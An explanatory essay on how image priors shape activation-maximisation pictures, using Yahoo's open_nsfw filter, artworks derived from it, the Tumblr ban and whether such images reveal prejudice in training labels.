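Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.90 and a square of static a score of 0.9999. A search for the highest score ends at the static. If the search instead multiplies each score by $p(x)$, the probability of $x$ as a natural image, the photograph wins even if its $p(x)$ is only 12% higher. Any reasonable measure of $p(x)$ would put it vastly more than 12% higher. An image prior is anything that serves as $p(x)$, by restricting the search to natural-looking images or steering it towards them.

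Researchers wrote the earliest priors by hand, as rules. They subtracted a penalty $R(x)$ from the response and maximised $a(x) - R(x)$. One common penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is large for static and small for a clear sky. Other researchers penalised extreme pixel values, blurred the image slightly at every step, or shifted and rotated it at random so that no pattern could depend on exact positions. Such rules make small patches look natural but do little to make the whole picture coherent. An image for "bell pepper" might show shiny green pieces scattered across the frame instead of one pepper.

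Google brought the technique to wide attention in June 2015. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from noise and searched for an image that the network would classify as a banana. They reported that this did not work very well until they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. In another version, later known as DeepDream, they started from an existing picture, picked a layer of the network and amplified whatever that layer already responded to. A cloud that looked slightly like a bird became more birdlike at each step, until a detailed bird appeared. A network trained mostly on animals produced animals in the sky, and horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas.

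The most useful picture from Mordvintsev and colleagues showed dumbbells, every one with a muscular arm attached. They suggested that the network might never have received a photograph of a dumbbell without an arm. The labels were presumably correct, since a photograph of someone lifting a dumbbell does show a dumbbell. The search produced arms because they usually appeared with dumbbells in the photographs, much as gender was correlated with correct NSFW labels in the invented training set of 1,000 images.

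### Searching through a trained generator

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced the hand-written rules with a second network trained to generate images. Goh used this approach on Yahoo's filter a few months later.

The method starts from CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet with eight layers. Its sixth layer, fc6, summarises an image in 4,096 numbers. Dosovitskiy and Brox had already trained a generator, $G$, to reconstruct an image from those numbers. They trained it on ImageNet images so that its output would be close to the original pixel by pixel, produce similar features when run through CaffeNet again, and be classified as real by another network trained to tell generated images from real ones.

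To generate a picture, Nguyen and colleagues connected $G$ to the classifier they wanted to examine and froze both networks. The only thing that changes during the search is the code $y$, the list of 4,096 numbers that goes into $G$. At each step, $G$ turns the code into an image and the classifier responds to the image. The gradient then runs back from the chosen unit, through the classifier, through the pixels and through $G$, and shows how to adjust each number in the code. The search looks for

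$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \big( \Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda \|y\| \big), \qquad \lambda = 0.005$$

Here $\Phi_h(G(y))$ is unit $h$'s pre-softmax response to the generated image, and $\|y\|$ is the size of the code. The penalty discourages large codes. The method also clips every number in the code to between 0 and three standard deviations, a range measured by running real images through CaffeNet. The lower limit is 0 because fc6 never outputs negative numbers. The upper limit keeps the code roughly within the range $G$ was trained on. Nguyen and colleagues found that clipping improved the images substantially.

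CaffeNet takes in 154,587 colour values, about 38 times as many numbers as the code contains. More importantly, the search can no longer adjust pixels one by one. Changing one number in the code changes many pixels together, in ways that $G$ learned from photographs, and the search can only reach images that $G$ can produce. Generators trained on earlier layers of CaffeNet produced repeated fragments, probably because each number in those layers describes only a small part of the image. Each number in fc6 depends on the whole image, so it can help determine how many objects there are and where they go.

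The results looked far more like photographs than anything activation maximisation had produced before. The same paper used classifiers trained on altered images to test how much of that realism came from the classifier and how much from the generator. However, the pictures had little variety and tended to resemble the real images that activated the unit most. For units in CaffeNet's inner layers, the method also did badly on human and animal faces.

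The generator $G$ worked well with an AlexNet classifier trained on photographs of places, although $G$ had not been trained to generate such images. It worked less well with other architectures. Image quality fell for GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network, and fell further for a 50-layer residual network. This may be because $G$ had learned to invert CaffeNet's features and suited other designs less, or because the gradient deteriorates as it passes back through so many layers. The residual network was more accurate than GoogLeNet, with the right answer among its top five guesses 93.3% of the time against 88.9%, so poor accuracy does not explain its worse images. Yahoo's open_nsfw is a thinned version of the same 50-layer design, so it would probably produce rough images however well it detects pornography.

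Nguyen and colleagues also tried to activate two units at once. When they simply added the two responses together, the easier unit often took over and the other object never appeared. They therefore added a penalty for any difference between the responses:

$$\Phi_{h_1}(G(y)) + \Phi_{h_2}(G(y)) - \lambda\|y\| - \gamma\,\|\Phi_{h_1}(G(y)) - \Phi_{h_2}(G(y))\|$$

Combining "brambling", a small bird, with "dining table" gave a bird sitting on a table, while combining "brambling" with "goldfish" gave a red bird. The method does not determine whether two categories appear as separate objects in a scene or merge into one.

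### Direct Ascent Synthesis

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) avoids static without a trained generator. It returns to optimising the image directly, but changes how the search stores the image. Using CLIP, which compares images with texts, it searches for the image whose embedding is most similar to that of a written description.

In their method, the image is a sum of layers at different resolutions. The coarsest layer is a single pixel that tints the whole picture, and the finest is a full grid of 224 by 224. If $P_r$ is the layer with $r \times r$ pixels, the image is

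$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\Big(\sum_{r} \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

The resize function stretches each layer to full size, and tanh squeezes their sum so that every colour value is between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the layers at the same time.

Suppose, for example, that four pixels share one coarse value and each also has its own fine value. If the gradient is +1 at every pixel, the gradient of the coarse value is the sum of these, 4. With a step size of 0.1, each pixel rises by 0.1 from its fine value and 0.4 from the coarse one, 0.5 in total. If the gradient is instead +1, −1, +1, −1, the sum is zero, so the coarse value doesn't change and each pixel moves by only 0.1. Broad patterns therefore grow five times as fast as a checkerboard, and the difference is even larger with layers at many resolutions.

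The layers only change which high-scoring image the search is likely to reach first. Static is still possible, since the finest layer could produce any image by itself. In the 2016 method, by contrast, $G$ cannot produce most kinds of static.

Fort and Whitaker combined the layers with random shifts and noise. At each step, CLIP scored 32 copies of the image, shifted by up to 56 pixels in each direction, with noise of standard deviation 0.2. A pattern that scores well only when every pixel is in exactly the right place fails in most of these copies, so it gains little. The search used a canvas of 336 by 336 pixels to leave room for the shifts, and kept the middle. It ran for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.2 and averaged the gradients of three CLIP models, although one model was enough.

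Optimising the pixels directly produced static. Using shifts, noise and several models produced the beginnings of structure, and adding the layers produced recognisable scenes, such as a volcano erupting or Cambridge on a winter night. As in photographs, doubling the fineness of detail in the generated images cut its strength (its power) to about a quarter. Most of the other evidence is example pictures. Quality varied between runs and descriptions, and some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory of why the layers prevent static. The four-pixel case explains why broad patterns have an early advantage, but not why they develop into recognisable scenes.

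Fort and Whitaker conclude that classifiers and similar models contain much more of what is needed to generate images than researchers had assumed. The pictures support this for CLIP, since the image layers contain no information about volcanoes. But CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images, and its embedding gives the search 512 numbers to match, while an NSFW filter gives it a single score. Fort and Whitaker did not try an NSFW filter.

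The scoring model can also supply part of the prior. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models further on ImageNet so that changing each colour value by up to 4 of its 255 steps would no longer alter an image's embedding much. They then started from noisy grey and optimised the pixels directly, without a generator or layers. Ordinary CLIP gave mainly noise, but the retrained models gave clearly recognisable subjects. The extra training weakens the effect of the thousands of small coordinated shifts in the earlier arithmetic, so the search has to make changes that a person can see.

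### Guiding a diffusion model

Most image generators in recent years have been diffusion models. To train one, developers add noise to images and teach a network to predict that noise. The trained network generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step. Each step moves the result towards images like those in the training data, so the model acts as an image prior.

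Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used a classifier to steer this process, a technique called classifier guidance. At each step, the diffusion model proposes an average next image $\mu$ and a spread $\Sigma$ around it. The classifier's gradient shifts the average towards a chosen label $y$:

$$\mu' = \mu + s_g\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y|x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, and $s_g$ sets the strength of the guidance. The rule follows from the product $p(x)\,p(y|x)$, where the diffusion model approximates $p(x)$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the two gradients are added.

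In theory, a strength of 1 is correct. When Dhariwal and Nichol tried it on a model trained without labels, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of about 50% for the intended class, but the images did not look like that class. At a strength of 10, the probability rose to nearly 100% and the requested corgis looked like corgis. Multiplying the gradient by 10 has the same effect as raising the classifier's probability to the tenth power. An image with a probability of 0.9 is then weighted about 357 times as heavily as one with 0.5, instead of 1.8 times. The generated images are therefore concentrated among those the classifier scores highest. Between strengths of 1 and 10, a standard measure of how much of the variety in real images the model covers fell from 0.65 to 0.44, while the share of generated images that looked realistic by a related measure rose from 0.56 to 0.76.

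An ordinary filter is hard to use in this process because the image is full of noise for most of the steps. Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifiers on noisy images for this reason. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier without such training. They trained it on clean photographs of celebrities to recognise the label "female", then added noise in 400 steps. Before a quarter of the steps were over, the classifier was guessing at random, and its gradient pointed in very different directions from one step to the next.

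To fix this, they had the diffusion model estimate the finished image at each step and gave the classifier that estimate. This restored much of the accuracy but left the gradient less stable than that of a classifier trained on noisy images, so they also averaged the gradient over many steps. With both changes, a classifier trained only on clean images could guide the generator. According to *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025), another problem is that ordinary classifiers often become nearly certain of the label too early, and the guidance then vanishes for the remaining steps. This happens because the factor $(1-s)$ in the gradient of the log score approaches zero as the score $s$ approaches 1.

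Developers soon found a way to guide image generation without a separate classifier. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), Ho and Salimans trained a diffusion model to work both with and without a label, and combined its two predictions to strengthen the label's influence. The older method is still used in a broader form. *Generative Models* (2026) describes guidance by scoring functions that are not limited to fixed categories, and developers also optimise images for reward models, which often learn their scores from human preferences.

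### What each method adds

The classifier supplies a score and a gradient in every case. Everything else comes from somewhere other than the filter and its labels:

| Method | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Plain activation maximisation | A starting image and a step size |
| Hand-made priors | Rules about smoothness, colour or position |
| DeepDream | An existing picture, in most cases |
| Trained generator (2016) | A network that learned to draw from ImageNet, and limits on its code measured on real images |
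| Direct Ascent Synthesis | Layers at many resolutions, shifts and noise, but no further images |
| Retrained CLIP | More training on ImageNet, against small changes |
| Classifier guidance | A diffusion model trained on images, and usually a classifier trained on noisy ones |

The researchers' own taste also shapes the images. Fort and Whitaker added instructions to many of their descriptions to steer the search towards dramatic lighting and away from written words. Without the instructions about words, CLIP tends to spell out the subject in the picture. In the 2016 experiments, Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly a unit responded and how recognisable its picture was, so they could not use the response to choose the best settings. They tried settings at random and kept those that gave the best-looking images, including the penalty weight of 0.005.

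## What Yahoo's pornography filter produced when run in reverse

In October 2016 Gabriel Goh, then a doctoral researcher, connected open_nsfw to the kind of trained generator that Nguyen and colleagues had introduced that year. In *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw*, Goh first fed the generator random numbers, without any search. The pictures looked mostly like abstract art and scored low on open_nsfw.

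This gives a useful baseline. If the generator had drawn flesh whatever numbers it received, the scores would have been high from the start, so the generator alone can't explain the later pictures. (It did have to be capable of drawing such things.)

Goh then searched for images with high scores, and the post calls the results "clearly pornographic". The writer at Gizmodo Australia agreed and reported that they consisted largely of penises.

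### Why the safest pictures were landscapes

Goh found that random pictures had small scores, but not as close to zero as most should have been if "acceptable" only meant that a picture contained no nudity. Goh then ran the search in the opposite direction, looking for images with lower scores, and it produced hills, streams and "generally pleasant scenery".

The filter's last layer explains how this can happen. It takes in 1,024 numbers, $h_1$ to $h_{1024}$, each measuring how strongly some visual feature is present. The gap between the NSFW unit and the acceptable unit, which fixes the score, is a weighted sum of them:

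$$z_N - z_S = b + \sum_{i=1}^{1024} w_i h_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the NSFW unit's weight for a feature minus the acceptable unit's weight for it, and $b$ is a constant. $h_i$ is never negative, because the network replaces negative values with zero before this layer. A feature with a positive $w_i$ therefore raises the score when it is present and doesn't change it when absent. To get a very low score, a picture needs features with negative weights.

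Suppose that $b$ is −1 and that the features of a random abstract picture add up to −1.5. The gap is −2.5 and the score is 0.076. If faint traces of something like skin were contributing +0.5, removing them would lower the gap to −3 and the score to 0.047. After that there is nothing sexual left to remove. Adding scenery worth another −3 would bring the score down to 0.0025. (All these values are invented.)

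Goh thought the scenery was probably an artefact of the acceptable images in Yahoo's training set. He considered the rule fair for most purposes, since pornography rarely has a pastoral painting in the background. His explanation seems likely, but Yahoo never described its acceptable images, so nobody outside the company can check. The generator also influenced the results. If the acceptable images had included many screenshots or pages of text, those might have lowered the score just as well, but a generator trained on photographs of animals and objects might have been unable to draw them.

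The project Possible Bodies reprinted Goh's pictures as two zines for a festival in Barcelona, *sfw* (2017) for the safe images and *nsfw* (2017) for those at the other end of the scale. *sfw* notes another difference between the extremes, contrasting the "zoomed-in pornographic image" with the "zoomed-out pastoral landscape". The filter may therefore have learned about camera distance as well as bodies, though Goh's experiment can't separate the two. *sfw* also says that the tag "not safe for work" is meant for an employee who wants to keep a job.

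Goh next tried to activate both output units at once. One unit still dominated, but the other contributed enough to give the pictures "a very different flavor". Gizmodo Australia compared them to Salvador Dalí's work.

Ordinary training ties the two units together, although Goh describes them as independent. For every image, the loss pushes the units' values, and changes their incoming weights, by equal amounts in opposite directions. The units are therefore likely to end up nearly opposite, apart from what remains of their random starting weights. It would then be hard to raise both at once, which may be why one prevailed. This doesn't affect the explanation of the landscapes, because the score depends only on the difference between the two values.

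### Beaches, concerts and deserts

For the last part of the experiment, Goh added a second classifier. This was places-CNN, a network from MIT that recognises types of scene. The search now tried to raise the response for a scene, such as "beach", together with the NSFW score. Goh published the pictures in pairs of rows, one labelled SFW (safe for work) and one labelled NSFW, with open_nsfw's score for each picture. Six of the eight scenes with scores were:

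| Scene | Scores of five SFW images | Scores of five NSFW images |
|---|---|---|
| Concert | 0.0003 to 0.006 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Canyon | 0.0001 to 0.02 | 0.6 to 1 |
| Beach | 0.007 to 0.04 | all 1 |
| Volcano | 0.004 to 0.05 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Tower | 0.0007 to 0.4 | all 1 |
| Desert | 0.06 to 0.9 | all 1 |

Across all eight scenes, 38 of the 40 NSFW images scored 0.9 or more, and 36 of the 40 SFW images scored below 0.2, which Yahoo called probably safe. Scenery had earlier produced minimal scores, but a picture could resemble a beach and still score 1, because the features that raise the gap only have to outweigh those that lower it.

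Three of the four exceptions among the SFW images were deserts, scoring 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the fourth was a tower, scoring 0.4. Goh did not explain why the deserts scored high. Smooth, sand-coloured curves may resemble skin closely enough to raise the score, and if so, a desert is one landscape that doesn't indicate a safe image. But these were five generated pictures, and Goh published only favourites, so the scores are weak evidence of how often open_nsfw would flag a photograph of a real desert.

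The NSFW pictures ranged from "garishly explicit" to subtle. Goh found the subtle ones more interesting because they looked innocent at first. According to Goh, the sexual elements were all there, "just hidden in plain sight", and impossible to unsee once noticed. So Goh did not regard these pictures as adversarial examples, which are images altered in ways a person doesn't notice so that a classifier gets them wrong.

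That may be true, but Goh's readers had seen a warning about nudity at the top of the page and a heading that mentioned pareidolia, the tendency to find familiar shapes in random patterns. People who know what a picture is supposed to contain are good at finding it. A fairer test, which Goh's post doesn't describe, would mix the pictures with ordinary generated beaches and volcanoes and show them to viewers who didn't know where any of them came from.

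### Jake Elwes's *Machine Learning Porn*

Others soon described these pictures as a machine's dreams. Within weeks, Active Archives reported Goh's experiment under the title *NSFW "dreams"* (2016). The artist Jake Elwes, who credits Goh with discovering the technique, used the same pairing of filter and generator to make a 12-minute video, *Machine Learning Porn* (Elwes, 2016). The Ars Electronica festival showed it in 2017, and the festival's page for the work calls it "an AI daydreaming of sex". According to OpenSea, a marketplace listing a later digital edition, the 2016 video exists in five physical editions. A 2022 version adds a track by the producer Breaka and a computer-generated voice that Elwes describes as non-binary.

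Elwes writes that the forms move between the yonic and the phallic, shapes that suggest female and male genitals, and are "not gendered in a binary sense". Elsewhere, Elwes describes the work as "glitching oppressive algorithms". This is hard to refute as a reading of the video, but it leaves out a good deal about the filter. Elwes says that the network learned from thousands of graphic images, "independently working out what they had in common", but Yahoo's network also needed acceptable images, and the company's editors had labelled both kinds. The filter gave a single score for pornography of every kind and was not trained to tell male from female, so a search for high scores would not necessarily keep the sexes apart.

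The art historian Andreas Broeckmann drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same video. In *Inordinate Images*, published in Espace art actuel, Broeckmann dismissed Elwes's earlier claim that the pictures are the AI's "pornographic fantasies" and called them a reinterpretation of images that people had collected and tagged. Broeckmann saw many of the video's segments, which are about 20 seconds long, develop from vague surfaces towards phallic penetration, and suggested that a phallocentric idea of sex might be built into the model, perhaps because certain kinds of image had more weight in training.

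The search method may explain part of this. A search of this kind usually starts from a picture with a low score and ends at one with a high score. If Elwes's segments follow the search, they would move from vague to explicit whatever idea of sex the labels contained. That doesn't explain why the explicit end was so often phallic, and Broeckmann's suggestion remains a possible reason. Gizmodo Australia had also noticed phallic imagery in Goh's pictures.

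The most recent critical essay, by Cristina Voto of the University of Turin, gives more weight to the vagueness itself. It appeared in *Virtual Sex* (Asman, Maina and Malaspina, 2025), a special issue of a journal on images, and compares Elwes's video with AI-generated nude self-portraits by the artist Arvida Byström. Voto argues that ordinary pornography makes bodies fully visible and available, while these works keep the viewer at a distance. Voto reads the faceless, dissolving shapes in Elwes's video as traces of what a censoring system "tries to erase", and as showing what the system "believes sex looks like".

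Voto is right that the video doesn't show a coherent body. But this is weak evidence about the filter, because the 2016 generator worked poorly with residual networks like Yahoo's and had trouble with faces even when paired with an ordinary ImageNet classifier. A better generator might have produced whole people with the same filter. Yahoo also trained the filter only to score images, not to erase anything.

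### Tom White's abstract prints

No one who wrote about Goh's and Elwes's pictures doubted that they looked sexual. Tom White, an artist who teaches at a design school, set out instead to make pictures that filters would rate as sexual but people would not. He had already written software that draws objects classifiers recognise, such as a cello or an electric fan. It starts with a few coloured shapes, changes them at random and keeps the changes that raise the classifiers' scores. The software needs no gradient, so it can also work with a company's online service that returns scores but gives no access to the underlying network.

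White wanted the scores to survive printing, so the software tested each design with its ink layers slightly misaligned, under different lighting and from different angles. White used six ImageNet classifiers to design one early print, of a tick, then photographed it and tested the photograph on a classifier that had not been used in the design. The print scored higher than all fifty tick photographs in ImageNet's official validation set.

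*Synthetic Abstractions* (White, 2018) targeted three filters: Google's SafeSearch, Amazon's Rekognition and Yahoo's open_nsfw. The first results were two prints made of bright, flat shapes. Photographs of both scored strongly as "Racy" with Google, "Explicit Nudity" with Amazon and "Not Safe for Work" with Yahoo. White had no access to any of the filters' training data and could not say why the shapes had this effect.

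White suggested that the three filters might have "some shared understanding" of the print. Their agreement doesn't show this, because the search had selected the shapes for their effect on those three filters. The evidence would be stronger if a filter White had not used also flagged them. The tick print had passed such a test, but White wrote that it was still unclear how well the new results would generalise.

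A comparison with other art has a similar weakness. White ran the filters on 20,000 prints in the collection of New York's Museum of Modern Art. Bailey (2018) reports in *AI Artists Expose "Kinks" In Algorithmic Censorship* that Google and Amazon would have blocked White's *Mustard Dream* before any of the prints. *Tobacco Rose*, a 1965 print by the pop artist Mel Ramos, ranked second. Amazon's service gave *Mustard Dream* 92.4% for explicit nudity. The result shows how far an abstract picture can outscore figurative art, but White's software worked only to raise such a score, which did not exist when Ramos made his print.

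The effect has lasted longer than White expected. *Crimson Dream*, the Le Random collection's page on another work in the series, says that Google's image-analysis service still rated that work as likely "Adult" and very likely "Racy" five years later. In an interview with Meier, also titled *Synthetic Abstractions*, White said that Google's image search still blurred several of the pictures after seven or eight years, although the trick had become less effective as the filters improved. Le Random's check is better evidence, because a web search can also draw on the words around a picture. White told Meier that the printed versions often had a weaker effect than the digital originals. White doesn't know whether the pictures show a man, a woman or any nudity.

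### The Tumblr ban

A fourth filter arrived a few months after White's first NSFW prints. On 3 December 2018 Tumblr, a blogging service with large communities devoted to erotic art and sexuality, announced that it would ban adult content from 17 December. Apple had removed Tumblr's app from its store the month before because of child sexual abuse images on the service. BuzzFeed News' *People Are Saying That They're Leaving Tumblr Because Of Its New Ban* quotes Tumblr's definition of adult content, which covered images of "real-life human genitals or female-presenting" nipples. Like the rule in *SafeVision* about covered body parts, the definition set different standards for women and men.

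Tumblr enforced the rule with an automated filter, which flagged *Mustard Dream*. White's prints needed an independent test, but this one was not very independent if Tumblr's filter was derived from Yahoo's. Yahoo had owned Tumblr from 2013 to 2017 (Pilipets and Paasonen, *Nipples, memes, and algorithmic failure*, 2020). When the ban came, Tumblr belonged to Oath, a division of Verizon (Euronews, *Tumblr to ban all adult content*, 2018).

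The other reason is that Tumblr's filter flagged many kinds of harmless images. Pilipets and Paasonen, who studied 7,306 posts about the ban, mention fully clothed selfies, whales, dolphins and the cartoon cat Garfield. The most widely shared image in their collection was a screenshot showing that Tumblr had flagged its own announcement of the ban. *What Tumblr's Ban on 'Adult Content' Actually Did*, published by the digital-rights group EFF, describes the case of Sarah Burstein, a law professor who posted drawings from design patents. The filter flagged images of a boot scrubber, a tyre, a hanger, several pillows and an inflatable flamingo, nearly all of them black-and-white line drawings. Because the filter flagged so many harmless images, a flag on an abstract print is not very significant.

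Mario Klingemann responded to the ban with *eroGANous*, a series made with BigGAN, which generates photographic images. Bailey reports that Klingemann "evolved" BigGAN's pictures for "maximum NSFW-ness" and posted them on Tumblr, whose filter was "not happy about them". Bailey found White's prints humorous and Klingemann's pictures often dark and disturbing.

Klingemann told Bailey that automated censorship would make the world "sterile", but he also predicted a way around it. Anyone who can use a classifier to raise an image's score can also use it to lower the score, so an artist could alter a sexual picture too slightly for people to notice but enough to pass the filter. The result would be the reverse of *Mustard Dream*, sexual to people but acceptable to the filter. Censors would then have to retrain their filters, and artists would have to find new alterations.

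### Why some pictures fooled only the filter

Goh and White both produced images that open_nsfw scored highly, but people called Goh's pornographic, while White's were coloured shapes. White was also optimising for two other filters, but the results probably differed more because of what each system could draw. Goh's generator had been trained on photographs, so every picture it could produce had something of a photograph's textures and forms. White's software could only arrange flat areas of ink, which would never have looked much like a photograph of a body, and the search kept whatever raised the scores. Klingemann's generator had also been trained on photographs, and by Bailey's account its results were also far from innocuous.

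Robustness doesn't explain the difference. White's designs had to survive printing, which would defeat the fragile static described earlier, but people still saw only abstract art in them.

Some pictures also mislead both people and filters. For *Does AI have a dirty mind, too?*, Migdał's co-author chose 50 innocent photographs that look indecent at first glance, such as one of an armpit, and ran them through eight public filters, including the one that Gant Laborde's company had released. The filters often disagreed, and they were less likely to flag a picture when the suspicious part was small or abstract. White's prints are therefore unusual, and producing them took a deliberate search. A person's first impression of a photograph often matched the filter's mistake, but the person could look again and work out what it showed.

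## What a generated image can and cannot show about prejudice

When Andreas Broeckmann watched Elwes's video and suspected a phallocentric idea of sex in the model, the argument ran from the look of some generated pictures to the choices of the people who had collected and tagged the training images. Arguments like this usually combine four claims:

1. The classifier links a feature, such as a woman's bare shoulders, to the NSFW category.
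2. It uses that link when it scores real photographs.
3. The link came from the labels, and not from the choice of training images, from pretraining or from the image prior.
4. Those labels express prejudice.

Some of these can be true while others are false. In the invented training set where women appeared in 90% of the NSFW images, a classifier would link gender to the category and use that link when classifying photographs, even though every label was correct. Conversely, suppose a few of Yahoo's editors had marked photographs of two men kissing as NSFW, but not matching photographs of a man and a woman. Their labels would reflect prejudice, but a few dozen of them in a large training set might have no effect on the network, and then no search would reveal them.

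### Testing the claims on hills and streams

Goh got hills and streams by searching for the lowest-scoring images. They make a good test case because hardly anyone would suspect that prejudice produced them.

To show that the classifier links a feature to a category, a researcher has to show that the feature itself changes the score. Goh had part of this evidence. Random pictures from the same generator scored higher than the scenery, so the generator alone can't explain the difference. But "hills" is a viewer's name for a mixture of colours, textures and layout, and the classifier may respond to green, to a horizon, or to the absence of anything large near the camera. A researcher could find out by altering one property at a time, such as turning the grass pink or cropping out the sky, and measuring how much the score changes. *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw* doesn't describe such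 a test, so we know only that something in these pictures lowers the score.

To test whether the filter uses the link on real photographs, one could compare its scores for photographs of the same person in front of hills, a brick wall and a bedroom, with everything else unchanged. This would directly measure how much the background contributes to the score of a borderline photograph. Goh's generated beaches, some of which scored 1 despite the scenery, don't show this.

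The link between hills and acceptable images would almost certainly have remained if other people had labelled the same images, since any labeller would accept a photograph of a stream. This counts against the claim that the link came from the labels. The choice of images is a more likely source, as Goh suspected, in which case correct labels would be enough to create the link. Pretraining may have contributed too. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include valleys, alps and lakesides, so the network could probably recognise scenery before fine-tuning, which only had to connect scenery to the acceptable unit. The generator, also trained on ImageNet, limited what a low-scoring picture could look like.

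A researcher would have to retrain the filter to separate these explanations, either without the landscapes, without pretraining, or on the same images with different labels, and repeat Goh's search each time. Nobody outside Yahoo can do this, because the company withheld the dataset. Yahoo did publish the weights, so outsiders can test the image prior by running the search with a generator trained on other pictures. If hills appeared again, the original generator would be a less likely cause, but the labels, the choice of images and pretraining would all remain possible.

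Evidence of prejudice has to come from the labelling itself, for example from the instructions or from matched pictures that the labellers treated differently. An editor who marks a stream as acceptable treats nobody unfairly, so in the case of the hills the filter appears to have learned a strong link with no prejudice behind it. We could not have learned this from the pictures alone. Taking the explicit pictures as proof of prejudiced labelling relies on an inference that gives the wrong answer for the hills.

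### The best case for reading the images

When a photograph gets a high score, we can't tell from the score which part of it mattered. Nguyen and colleagues gave the example of a lawn mower on grass. If the photograph activates the "lawn mower" unit, the unit may be responding to the machine, the grass or both. But if an image generated from scratch to activate that unit also includes grass, the network has probably learned to respond to grass as well. Similarly, if images generated using an NSFW filter kept showing women when nothing required a woman, that would be some evidence that the filter associates women with the NSFW category.

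Nguyen and colleagues also tracked how such associations changed during training. Early on, the pictures for "swimming trunks" showed people against a blue ocean. The garment dominated the pictures only after about 300,000 training steps. A generated picture can therefore reveal that a network relies on an object's surroundings, which its accuracy alone would not show.

The generator had also learned from photographs of lawn mowers, so it could have supplied the grass by itself. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three more networks of CaffeNet's design. Each network learned 2,000 classes, made up of the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and a second version of each with altered images. They altered the images for one network by cutting them into quarters and reassembling the pieces in random order, for another by swapping the colour channels, and for the third by blurring. They then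 ran the search on all three networks with the same generator as before, which had learned only from normal photographs.

The pictures for the ordinary classes often had coherent shapes, realistic colours and sharp detail, while those for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail. The same generator produced both sets, so the differences must have come from what each network had learned. This is strong evidence that Goh's pictures do not come from the generator alone.

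Another of their experiments links the generated pictures to the mix of training photographs in a class. Some units produced a complete object, such as a table lamp with its base and shade, while others produced only fragments, such as patches of a dog's fur. In five classes with poor pictures, 2% (school buses) to 18% (cups) of the training photographs showed the object in a standard view. In five classes with good pictures, the share was 19% (joysticks) to 49% (bramblings). Nguyen and colleagues moved the standard views from the first five classes into new classes and trained another network. Its units for the new classes produced whole school buses with wheels and windows, and terriers standing on their feet.

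This gives some support to Broeckmann's suggestion that certain kinds of image had more weight in training. If a search on open_nsfw often ends in phallic close-ups, the pornography Yahoo trained it on may well have contained many of them. The experiment also shows that labels can visibly affect the generated images, since the new network learned from largely the same photographs sorted by a different rule.

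However, Nguyen and colleagues knew which rule they had changed, and they had pictures from before and after the change. For Yahoo's filter, there is only one set of pictures and no record of the rule. The conditions were also unusually favourable. The altered networks had the design that worked best with the generator, while Yahoo's filter has the residual design, which gave worse pictures. The alterations also affected every image in a class, and it is easy to see when the quarters of a photograph have been shuffled. A prejudice that changed 3% of the labels would be much harder to see.

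The same approach could test for prejudice more directly. Researchers could train two filters on the same photographs, one with labels that treat everyone's bare shoulders alike and one with a stricter rule for women. They would use the same generator to make pairs of pictures, one from each filter, and ask people to pick the picture from the stricter filter without being told which was which. With 20 pairs, someone guessing would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time. If viewers couldn't detect a bias the researchers had added on purpose, their impressions of Goh's pictures would be poor evidence of an unknown bias.

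### Two filters with the same extremes

Suppose we generate the images that two NSFW filters, A and B, score highest and lowest. Both filters give the same explicit picture, scored 0.999, and the same landscape, scored 0.001. But A gives ordinary photographs of women's faces a score of 0.8, while B gives them 0.1. With a threshold of 0.7, only A blocks them. The generated images can't show which filter does this, because they are the same for both.

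Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved a general version of this point. Let $f(x)$ be the response to an image $x$, and let $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$ be its highest and lowest possible values. Someone who knows only the two extreme images and their values can always guess the midpoint, $m$, for any other image, and the error will be at most half the range:

$$|f(x) - m| \le f_{\max} - m, \qquad \text{where } m = \tfrac{1}{2}(f_{\min} + f_{\max})$$

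For filters A and B, the midpoint is 0.5 and the largest possible error is 0.499. The theorem states that for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the extremes can guarantee a smaller error. For example, a guess about women's faces that uses only the extremes must be the same for both filters. Their true scores are 0.7 apart, so the guess is wrong by at least 0.35 for one of them.

The proof uses very simple functions. Over a series of pictures that changes gradually from the landscape to the explicit picture, one network could keep its score at the minimum for the first half and raise it steadily to the maximum in the second. Another could raise its score steadily to the maximum in the first half and keep it there in the second. Both networks give the landscape the minimum score and the explicit picture the maximum, but their scores for the middle picture differ by the entire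 range.

Geirhos and colleagues also considered an easier task, predicting only whether an image's value is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The extremes can't guarantee a correct answer here either, unless the function is known to change slowly from one image to the next. In their analysis, exact prediction is possible only when the function is constant or is a straight line with a single input, and Yahoo's filter has 150,528 inputs.

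The search can also miss a milder bias than filter A's when the score is already close to 1. Suppose a filter adds 0.5 to the gap $z_N - z_S$ whenever it detects a woman. For a borderline photograph with a gap of 0.6, this raises the score from 0.65 to 0.75, which takes it over a threshold of 0.7. For an explicit picture with a gap of 10, the same bias raises the score only from 0.99995 to 0.99997. A search that maximises the logarithm of the score has almost no gradient at that point, so it may never add the features that would reveal the bias, even though the bias determines whether the borderline photograph exceeds the threshold.

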